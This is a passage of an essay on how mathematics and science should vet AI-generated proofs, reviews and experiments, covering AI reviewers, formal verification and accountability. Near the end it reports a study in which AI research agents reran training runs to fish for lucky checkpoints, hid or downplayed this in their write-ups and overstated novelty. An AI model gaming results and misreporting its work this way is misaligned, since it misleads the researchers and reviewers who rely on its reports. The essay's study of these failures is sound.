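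The rise from 21% to 90% overstates the progress because SPOT also contains duplicated images, none of which o3 found, and its grading was stricter. o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts.

Google also offered authors an earlier version of the tool to use before submitting papers to ICML and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In a survey, 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents said the tool had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. One described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Authors with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and a common complaint was that the tool had marked correct proofs as wrong.

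The share of errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and tested twelve systems. The best found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. With the same one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Gemini's score was far below its 55.2% in Google's test, which used different errors and a different prompt. If a journal says only that it uses "AI review", readers therefore learn little about how many errors that review is likely to catch.

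Many of the errors that AI reviewers report are real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) had people examine 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker flagged in 60 published papers about AI. They confirmed 263 (83%) and considered 86 substantive. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Only an AI reviewer had questioned why one of the papers described a device as having "no passivation", meaning no protective layer, but also as encapsulated in a polymer.

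These results don't establish that AI reviewers are better than people. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 errors, while the *BMJ* reviewers caught 29% of major errors, but the papers and errors were different. The tests also relied heavily on papers written by people and on planted errors, and an AI reviewer may overlook more mistakes in work by a similar model.

AI can also give feedback on human reviews. At ICLR 2025, an AI system did this for more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. According to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), 26.6% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions. The feedback was meant to make reviews clearer and more useful to authors, so these figures don't measure whether reviewers found more errors.

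### What an "AI-written" label does

Telling reviewers that an AI system did the work can lower a paper's score without making them check it more closely, even if the journal meant to encourage more care.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* took 150 conference submissions and changed only the section that states how the authors used AI. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any of the six AI reviewers' ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step, three of the six gave significantly lower ratings, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. When it said that AI had done everything, all six gave lower ratings, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. That version was the only one to mention AI use without saying that the authors took responsibility for the paper, which may explain part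 of the drop in ratings.

Small penalties can change decisions when many papers have similar scores. The study simulated a conference that accepts the top-rated 27.4% of papers, then added a disclosure of agent use to one accepted paper at a time. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the rejection rate for these papers was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than in a second review without it.

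The First Proof results suggest that a lower initial estimate can be reasonable for unfiltered AI work. But these reviewers had the whole paper, and they lowered its score without examining any code or data. This penalizes sound and unsound papers alike. The reasonable response to a warning about how someone produced a result is to check the parts that might have gone wrong.

According to *Disclosure Bias*, no known experiment had tested whether a statement disclosing AI use alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the effect in its title, but it studied online posts rather than research papers. *Disclosure Bias* also cites work by Akpinar and colleagues, who showed machine-learning experts human-written, AI-written, and AI-edited versions of a paper's abstract. Experts who knew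 which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess.

Penalizing disclosed AI use also discourages authors from disclosing it. An analysis by He and Bu, cited in the same study, found that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. A journal could reduce the harm by using the disclosure to decide which checks a paper needs and hiding it from whoever scores the paper.

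### Cheap writing and costly checking

Even a perfectly alert reviewer can read only so many papers. Ma argues that people used to write fewer bad papers because a plausible manuscript took time and expertise. AI has made plausible manuscripts easy to produce, but each reader still has to work through the argument. Peer review can keep up only while the number of papers multiplied by the effort of checking each one stays within what reviewers can manage. Ma adds that better AI won't solve this by itself, because careless authors can keep submitting the output of worse systems.

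In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process. Colleagues read a proof, criticise it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and their confidence grows as the proof survives. According to Fukui, they concluded that formal verification of computer programs could never do what proofs do for mathematics.

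In November 2026, two of them applied the argument to OpenAI's October release. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write in *The Industrialization of Noise* that the cost of producing an argument has fallen to zero while human attention is still limited. They object that OpenAI expects mathematicians to work as its unpaid moderators. They think a machine check can't replace the social process because it shows only whether a proof passed. They suggest that a developer choose one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the work and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a talk would give the result an audience without certifying it.

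DeMillo and Lipton argue that the producer of a result should do the work of showing that it deserves attention. They don't ask for a higher standard of correctness for AI. They write of the various grounds for believing a result, "None should acquire epistemic authority on the basis of provenance alone."

They are less convincing when they dismiss formal checking. They predict that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems, yet in the same month several kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They are right that one false lemma in a shared library could make every statement provable, but developers can fix a faulty kernel and recheck the whole library in minutes, while nobody could ask referees to reread a century of papers.

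Fukui argues that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is a social process but wrong about where that process would lead. The certification of the Riemann proof supports this. People still checked and compared one another's work, but they no longer had to follow every step of the proof to establish that it was correct.

AI reviewers reduce the work of checking informal proofs, but by less than their price suggests. The best system in Litvak's test cost 30 cents a paper, so reviewing all 722 manuscripts in the October release would cost about $220. But it made 512 comments on ten papers, a rate that would produce about 37,000 comments on the full release. Assessing them at five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, roughly half the time that ordinary refereeing would need. Running the same model again may not help. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and caught no additional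 errors, and Jayaram and colleagues warn that repeated runs leave people with many more false alarms to sort through.

### Better procedures and more work for authors

Complacency is a reason to change how reviewers work rather than to require more confidence in machine-generated results, because a referee who trusts a paper too much may report 99% confidence as readily as 95%.

Telling referees to be careful probably won't help much, because instructions do little to reduce automation bias. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. A journal could try something similar by occasionally sending referees a paper with planted errors and then telling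 them what they missed. This would take scarce reviewing time, so a journal should test it on a small scale first. It could also ask referees to list the steps they verified and return to the hardest one before giving a verdict.

To help referees find missing steps, Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a map that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author makes it once, and it saves every later reader time. A referee can then look for claims with no support instead of trying to notice a gap in smooth prose. An AI system could fill in a blueprint with false links too, but each link would be a short claim that someone can check by itself.

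Authors can also run an AI check before they submit, as Gehrunger recommends in Proofs and Prompts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers are wrong and referees catch 70% of them, so 90 get through. Google's tool found 90% of the proof errors from SPOT. If the authors' check finds the same share of the wrong papers, and the authors repair or withdraw those, 30 wrong papers reach the referees. Even if the referees become complacent and catch only half of these, 15 get through. The journal should then use a different checker, because the remaining errors are the ones the authors' tool missed.

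A journal could require this check of all authors and ask them to answer each comment from the checker by fixing the problem or explaining why there isn't one. At the rate in Litvak's test, a person with one paper would have about 50 comments to answer, while a company with 722 would have about 37,000. The rule would therefore restore some of the effort that used to discourage people from submitting unchecked work.

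## Whether a person must understand the result

Even if a proof had passed every check and nobody doubted the theorem, some mathematicians would hesitate to call it established if no person understood why it was true. Better refereeing wouldn't satisfy them, because they aren't worried about errors.

Someone has to understand what a theorem claims, but people disagree about whether anyone must also understand why its proof works before others build on the result.

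### Thurston on the purpose of mathematics

Thurston (1994) gave the classic argument that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He compared answers without understanding to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people new to computers often make and then find they didn't want. He thought the quarrel over the four-colour theorem arose because people also wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. But several people in Haken's Toronto audience did suspect errors in the proof's computer printouts.

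Thurston used "understanding" to mean more than following each step. A derivative, for example, can be thought of as the slope of a tangent, a rate of change, the best linear approximation to a function, or what the function looks like under an ever stronger microscope. Someone who can switch between these pictures understands derivatives better than someone who knows only the formal definition. Specialists who share such pictures can often explain the solution of a major problem to each other in minutes, though the written version takes 15 or 20 pages.

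Thurston also thought that understanding made mathematics reliable. He wrote that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at noticing weak ideas. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas before anyone could check the details. The proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994, so the experts were right about the approach but trusted the proof too soon. At the time, Thurston considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". Such proofs are now feasible, and when a theorem has one, its reliability no longer depends on readers who grasp the ideas.

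Thurston's other argument still applies, and he supported it from his own experience. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) faster than he could write them up, and his papers assumed background that few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field and graduate students had stopped entering it, although he thought many good questions remained. He concluded that people wanted to understand things for themselves, and to earn some credit, more than they wanted answers.

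Thurston worked differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, giving many talks and mailing course notes to about 1,200 people, who ran seminars on them. In 2010 he wrote that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding, as *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records. His foliation theorems were correct and came from a person, yet they helped lead mathematicians to leave the field. OpenAI's October release, with 372 families of results, could have the same effect on many fields at once.

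*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget he was defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, because he had given inspiring hints of a proof that he never fully published. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from the need for a reliable written record. They were worried about a mathematician who understood a result but hadn't written down the whole proof, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had a complete proof that nobody yet understood.

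### What provenance tells a reader

A human-written paper used to be evidence that somebody had understood the work, because nobody could have written it otherwise. Hadari and Koberda use their two identical papers to show that readers of the AI-written one can no longer presume that its author engaged with the argument.

That presumption was never entirely reliable. Hadari and Koberda describe a human author who carefully checks a series of mechanical manipulations without thinking much about what they mean, and another person who studies an AI-generated result deeply and explains it well. A reader who knew only how the two results were produced would guess wrongly about which person understood more. Reading the papers may not help either. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts contain sophisticated explanations, but these don't show that anyone at the company understood the proofs.

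Hadari and Koberda distinguish mathematical knowledge, which consists of results and the arguments supporting them, from understanding, which is a grasp of how the ideas fit together. When the Lean community certified the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians gained knowledge and could explain publicly why they accepted the theorem. But they could not yet explain why the argument worked, which of its ideas mattered, or where else those ideas might lead.

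This argument gives a journal a reason to check whether an author understands a paper, but no reason to doubt the theorem. The obvious way to check is to ask the author questions. STOC's 2027 rule that an author must explain each paper on video is a partial check, since viewers can't ask questions.

### Duties when nobody understands a paper

On 29 September 2026 AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which makes recommendations for AI companies. OpenAI had announced that it had many results but gave no details, and AGMAI had asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve. More than 600 replied. A "clear plurality" supported the recommendations, but a plurality may be less than half, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. AGMAI also said it would prefer companies to stop testing advanced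 problems on models that outside researchers can't use.

If a responsible mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI recommends the ordinary procedure of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it. This applies even if an AI system found the proof. If nobody understands the paper, the company that releases it takes on extra duties.

| What the company should do | What this helps with |
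| --- | --- |
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model rediscovered it | Credit |
| Produce a readable version of each proof, with a clear introduction and precise statements | Understanding |
| Deposit the paper in an independent repository that records later changes | Corrections |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Seeing how the result came about |
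| Formalise the proof as far as possible, and state what remains unformalised | Correctness |
| Explain how AI came to work on the problem and, for large releases, how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Judging how selective the release is |
| Pay for people to study the results, through existing non-profit organisations | Understanding |

Only some of these duties concern correctness, such as reporting the number of failures, which helps readers estimate how often the model is right. OpenAI's release a week later only partly met this request, because the total of about 4,000 problems doesn't show how the failed attempts ended. Human authors don't report their failures either, but the reason for asking would apply to anyone who submitted hundreds of papers chosen from thousands of attempts.

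The duty to pay could be expensive. If one mathematician needed a month to understand each family in the October release, understanding all 372 would take 31 years of work. AGMAI wants support to depend on how important and complex the results are, and it doesn't want AI companies to direct the work. Otherwise a company could choose which of its own theorems mathematicians study.

The group places extra duties only on papers that nobody understands, so a mathematician who has mastered an AI-generated proof faces none. The recommendations also cover how companies release results. A company could neglect several of the duties and still release a correct theorem.

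### Proofs that nobody has read

Gamburd separates a demonstration, which shows a person why something is true, from a certificate, which makes it certain without showing anyone why. He doesn't object to using computers, and he accepts the computer-assisted four-colour and Kepler proofs because people understood their strategy. He also approves of Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's AI-assisted work on fluid equations. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

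OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof troubled Gamburd more, since nobody had publicly reported reading all of it when he wrote, though he thinks people probably could. He most fears proofs so long and tangled that no one could follow them in a lifetime. He expects AI systems to produce them because training rewards a proof that the checker accepts, whether or not people can read it. For him, the turning point comes when "we accept one", meaning that a journal publishes it, it wins a prize and a field builds on it.

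Gamburd compares a theorem that no person understands to a medieval article of faith, which believers accepted on authority because they could not understand it. The comparison captures the lack of understanding but exaggerates the role of authority. Believers could not test an article of faith, while anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a proof-checking kernel or write a new one. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof for themselves. Gamburd counts the company that owns the AI system as part of the authority, but the kernel gives the same answer no matter who found the proof.

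In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, also calls trust in a Lean proof an appeal to authority. He believes results that Lean has verified, but finds the certificate a poor substitute for human scepticism. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. In her account, the sceptic, whose role Lean automates, resists until the argument leaves no choice but to accept the conclusion.

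A human sceptic, however, learns something from the dialogue. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points may try to picture a third, and the failed attempt shows them why there can't be one. A reader who is told only that a kernel accepted the proof doesn't gain that understanding.

Friedman says that he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. That may be a good rule for an individual mathematician, but it is too demanding as an acceptance standard. Mathematicians cite theorems they haven't studied, and on Burge's account of testimony they can still know those theorems are true by relying on competent sources.

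### Accepting first and understanding later

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a large test of what happens when a result is accepted before people understand it. Checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but the Lean community certified this one in a day. Alpöge released no readable paper with it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, most of which he expected to prove unnecessary.

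People began trying to understand the proof almost at once. On 1 December, eleven days after its release, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Hadari and Koberda report that OpenAI's October release also led to seminars, human-written explanations and attempts to generalise the results.

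Mathematicians evidently stayed interested after the proof was accepted, though a full lecture theatre doesn't show that anyone understands the whole proof. The Riemann hypothesis is also far more famous than most theorems. It may be that no one ever reads a minor result from the October release, especially if explaining it earns less credit than proving something new.

Klowden and Tao describe the informal reasoning that surrounds a proof, including why it works, whether it extends to other cases and how someone might reconstruct it. Human authors tend to supply some of this as they write. An AI system trained only on formal correctness could produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which are valid but teach the reader little. Other people could safely cite a theorem proved this way, but they would miss the pleasure of understanding it and have trouble adapting the method to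 a new problem.

Refusing to accept the theorem would be a strange response to not understanding it. If mathematicians couldn't accept a result until someone understood it, number theorists would have to keep listing the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption even after its truth was no longer in doubt, and readers couldn't tell it apart from assumptions that might be false.

It makes more sense to reward the people who explain a result. AGMAI's funding proposal would do this directly. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, responded to the proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that formal verification alone doesn't earn the prize, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof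 and broadly accept it. Delaying the prize gives people a reason to work on understanding the proof without stopping anyone from using the theorem.

### The charge of a double standard

Mathematicians often rely on human results they don't understand. Thurston learned as a graduate student that he could cite papers without reading them, as long as people in the field were comfortable with the result. He was suspicious at first, but found that when he asked about a doubtful claim, somebody could explain it or direct him to someone who could.

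Gamburd answers the charge of a double standard by comparing trust in an unread human proof to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could ask to see the demonstration. Nobody could do that with a proof too complicated for any human to follow. The difference is real, but by the same test, trust in the Navier–Stokes proof is also a promissory note, since Gamburd thinks people could still read it.

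Even a human result may not always have someone who understands it. In 1994, Thurston thought few mathematicians still understood the theory of foliations as it had stood when he worked on it. Its theorems would still be established if the last mathematician who understood them retired. Mathematicians expect someone to understand a new result, but they don't check later whether anyone still does.

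Philosophers have had a similar argument about algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or bail. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people hold these systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but those reasons may not be what led to the decision. Zerilli and colleagues would therefore ask an algorithm for the kind of reasons people give, without insisting on a full account of its inner workings.

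Other philosophers replied that a higher standard can be fair, because engineers are responsible for a program's design and can inspect and change it far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain. One example is the stability system on the Boeing 737 Max, which pushed a plane's nose down after a single sensor failed. To prevent another crash, people need to know that the design depended on one sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing explains very little. Some systems also rely on combinations of data that have no ordinary meaning, so there may be no humanlike reasons to report.

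Hill gives a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, denying that it is a double standard to be warier of opaque AI systems than of opaque human thinking. Human thinking is opaque in ways that are stable and similar from person to person. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so experience with one may be a poor guide to the next. Hill would be just as wary of a new kind of human who was equally unpredictable.

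Readers can check a proof's conclusion without knowing how the author found it, so mathematicians don't ask one another for a record of the thoughts that led to a lemma. By contrast, when a judge refuses bail, nobody can check whether the defendant would have reoffended, so people examine the reasoning behind the decision.

Hill's concern therefore matters little for a formal proof, since a sound kernel rejects an invalid step from any source. It matters more for an informal proof, because referees have long experience with human mistakes but much less with those of AI systems, whose typical mistakes may change with each new model. That is a good reason to check AI-generated informal proofs more closely, and editors give the same reason for closer checks when an expert writes in an unfamiliar field.

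AGMAI's request for prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning goes beyond what human authors have to supply. As a test of correctness, it would be a double standard. It is easier to defend as a substitute for an author, because when nobody can answer questions about a proof, a record of how it was produced may help readers understand it.

A journal could avoid the charge of a double standard by requiring that at least one person understand every new result, whether human or machine-generated. Most human papers would pass automatically. The rule would make sense for an informal proof, because a person who has worked through the argument adds evidence that it is correct, but it would add almost no evidence when a well-vetted statement has a formal proof.

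The rule would also be hard to apply. Thurston insisted on asking who understands what, and when. An author might follow every lemma of a proof without seeing why it works, or see the main idea without having checked the details. One person's understanding may also not satisfy other people, as with Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

### Who answers for the result

Accountability means that a known person or organisation answers questions about a result, corrects it when necessary, and has something to lose if it is wrong. According to AGMAI, authors have traditionally been expected to understand their paper, verify it and take full responsibility for it. AI makes it easier to separate these roles. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, and could have done so even if no one there understood them. An outside mathematician might fully understand one of the other papers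 but have no duty to correct it. Klowden and Tao add that whoever is responsible for the errors may not deserve credit for the insights.

Accountability is useful even after a kernel has accepted a proof. The written version may contain a lemma that the formal proof doesn't support, as with the Navier–Stokes paper, or credit an idea to the wrong person. The code may stop compiling after a software update. Somebody has to fix these problems, and understanding the proof doesn't oblige a reader to do it.

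Accountability also gives authors a reason to check a paper before they submit it, but it works poorly for an informal proof they don't understand. One assessment of OpenAI's August results reported an error that existed only because software had dropped the bar over a symbol. A person who understood the argument could have checked the original formula and quickly dismissed the objection. A company representative who didn't would have to find an expert or ask the model, which might repeat its own mistakes.

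The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* asks researchers to take responsibility for the correctness of their results. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. The objection would be fair against a rule requiring a mathematician to sign off on every line of a proof that several kernels had already accepted. It is less convincing against a rule that someone must deal with mistakes, since everyone who uses the result benefits from that.

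A company can do part of this job. OpenAI, the only author named on the October papers, can correct them, withdraw them or pay experts to examine complaints. But it may lose interest once it has a newer model to promote, and readers don't know which of its employees to ask. Papers by people have a similar problem, because human authors change jobs and die. A journal could ask everyone who submits a paper to name a person who will handle corrections, and to state separately whether that person understands the proof.

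## Discoveries and data analyses that no proof checker can settle

A company that takes responsibility for a theorem can cite a formal proof, but no such proof can establish a claim about the world, such as that low vitamin D causes depression or that a robot has made a new material. These claims depend on accurate instruments, and software can confirm that someone averaged a column of weights correctly but not that the scales worked. The sample also has to resemble the people or things the claim is about, and the analysis has to suit the instruments and the sample.

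Researchers choose which participants to leave out, which years to include and which statistical test to use, and competent people choose differently. Eigner and colleagues say that even a varied set of automatic tools doesn't cover empirical claims that need to be validated against data.

The final check on such a claim is to repeat the experiment or collect new data. This takes longer than running a proof checker and is less decisive. A sound replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will still miss it one time in five. A successful replication can also mislead, because a faulty instrument may give the same wrong reading twice.

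### Opaque systems as sources of ideas and evidence

Scientists often can't explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi proposes allowing opaque AI in discovery but not in justification.

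The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream was neither evidence for the idea nor a reason to reject it. Judging an idea true or false by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Mizrahi concludes that an AI system's hypothesis should go through the same tests as anyone else's. The tests must be open to other scientists, so the fact that a computer produced a result can't count as a reason to accept it.

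The rule works well for an AI system whose accuracy nobody has measured. It is too strict for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is Mizrahi's main example of an opaque system. Researchers can compare its predictions with shapes measured in a laboratory. If a program is right about 95 of 100 proteins outside its training data, its prediction for a similar protein is a good reason to believe the protein has that shape. Mizrahi objects that AlphaFold doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do, which is a real gap in understanding but doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

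Even when nobody knows why a language model chose a particular statistical analysis, anyone can read and rerun the program it wrote. Excluding the analysis because a model wrote it would repeat the genetic fallacy.

Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, argue that AI output can itself be evidence. They imagine AlphaPot, a system trained on scans of ancient pottery, which can accurately restore pots that researchers have broken on purpose. An archaeologist uses it to produce a complete model of a real pot that has a piece missing. If the model is evidence, it can support further claims, for example about trade between two communities, but if it is only a hypothesis, the archaeologist needs other evidence that the pot looked like that.

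Khosrowi and Finn argue that a computer's output can be evidence even if, as a sceptic would say, the computer only works out what its inputs already imply. They use an idea that the philosopher Wendy Parker developed for climate simulations. The output can be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who hasn't studied the thousands of pots in the training data can learn from AlphaPot what those pots suggest about this one. Khosrowi and Finn also explore the bolder claim that the output might be new evidence even for someone who has all the same scans but can't see the patterns in them. Nobody has written down the rules of Iberian pottery, so the system has to find patterns that no one has described.

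The strength of this evidence depends on how the system performs in tests. Suppose 30% of pots of a certain type had a spout. In tests, the system restores a spout to 90% of the pots that had one and wrongly adds one to 10% of those that didn't. If it gives the archaeologist's pot a spout, the probability that the pot really had one rises from 30% to 79%. Without the test figures, nobody could calculate this probability, and the restored spout would be only a suggestion.

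Archaeologists have rated pottery reconstructions by the AI system IberianVoxel between good and very good. Such ratings measure how convincing a reconstruction looks, which may differ from how accurate it is. A system that fills gaps with whatever is typical could make an unusual pot look ordinary, and an unusual pot may be the best sign of trade. So a journal that accepts AI output as evidence should ask how the system performed on similar cases with known answers. It could ask the same about a human expert's judgement.

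### Calculations that expose human mistakes

AI systems do very well on scientific problems when someone can recalculate the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under three dollars.

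At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had supplied them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers all turned out to be right. Anyone who had taken the human solutions as the standard would have rejected correct results. When a person and a machine disagree, it makes sense to recheck both, although this can't reveal a mistake they share.

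Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers to questions that had already been turned into well-defined calculations. They write that human experts are still needed to choose a good question and to change it when it proves too hard. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on complete research tasks and classified Astra's failures, some of which came from applying the wrong formula or theory. In one task, agents listed the sources of error in an experiment but left out the decay of atoms in highly excited states. The study attributes this omission to a lack of expert intuition. The AI reviewer that graded the work also made mistakes, and sometimes marked down an agent that had done the right thing.

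### Experiments that machines run

An early disputed machine-run experiment took place at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays, and software compared each pattern with the one predicted for the target.

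Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded in 2024 that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The software predicted crystals in which different metals occupy separate, regular positions. In the known compounds, the metals share those positions at random, which can produce a very similar X-ray pattern. Running the robots again would probably have produced the same powders and the same misreading, so the useful check was a different analysis by people outside the project.

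Peer review can be a weak check on this kind of work. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine learning ideas, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the papers. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers held no final review, so they could in theory still have rejected it.

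This is modest evidence of quality, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers independently had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. People had also picked the three from a larger set. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* reports that the system took about 15 hours and around $140 to produce a paper, so someone could easily generate dozens and submit the best. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

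Lu and colleagues also built an AI reviewer and compared it with human ones. Both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the average of their success rates on good and bad papers. The AI reviewer approved 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. In an earlier experiment at another conference, human reviewers approved only 17% of the papers that a second committee rejected, but they also turned down far more of the accepted papers than the AI did. A laboratory that used this AI reviewer as its only filter would submit a lot of weak work.

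Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used much better-informed reviewers. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

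The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Their main weakness was interpreting the results. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data and, when these failed, concluded that no signal of the change existed. A reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

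The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They also found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and both agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

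*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found less honest reporting. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a new training method, then compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

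Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs many times, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. A referee with only the papers would have had trouble discovering any of this, because the evidence was in the records of what the models had done.

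### Many hypotheses, one dataset

If someone runs a useless method ten times, and the scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Testing many hypotheses on one dataset causes the same kind of problem.

Researchers usually call a link between two variables statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This means that data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no link. Someone who runs 20 independent tests where no link exists has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant result.

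Suppose an epidemiologist uses background knowledge to pick 20 factors that might be linked to a disease, and 10 of them are. A study that detects 80% of real links and wrongly reports a link for 5% of the other factors will find, on average, 8 real links and half a false one, so about 94% of its findings are right. Now suppose a program tests 1,000 factors with the same error rates, and 20 have a real link. It will find, on average, 16 real links and 49 false ones, so only about 25% of its findings are right. The tests are as good as before, but a much smaller share of the hypotheses are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave this as one reason for false findings long before large language models existed. If the program's owner publishes 65 papers with one link each, readers won't see the other 935 tests.

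The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is well suited to this kind of search. It collects interview and examination data from about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, anyone can download the data, and the latest release has more than 700 variables. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could correlate all the variables and look for significant pairs without a hypothesis. Seven hundred variables make 244,650 pairs. If no two of them were related, about 12,000 pairs would still be significant at the 5% level.

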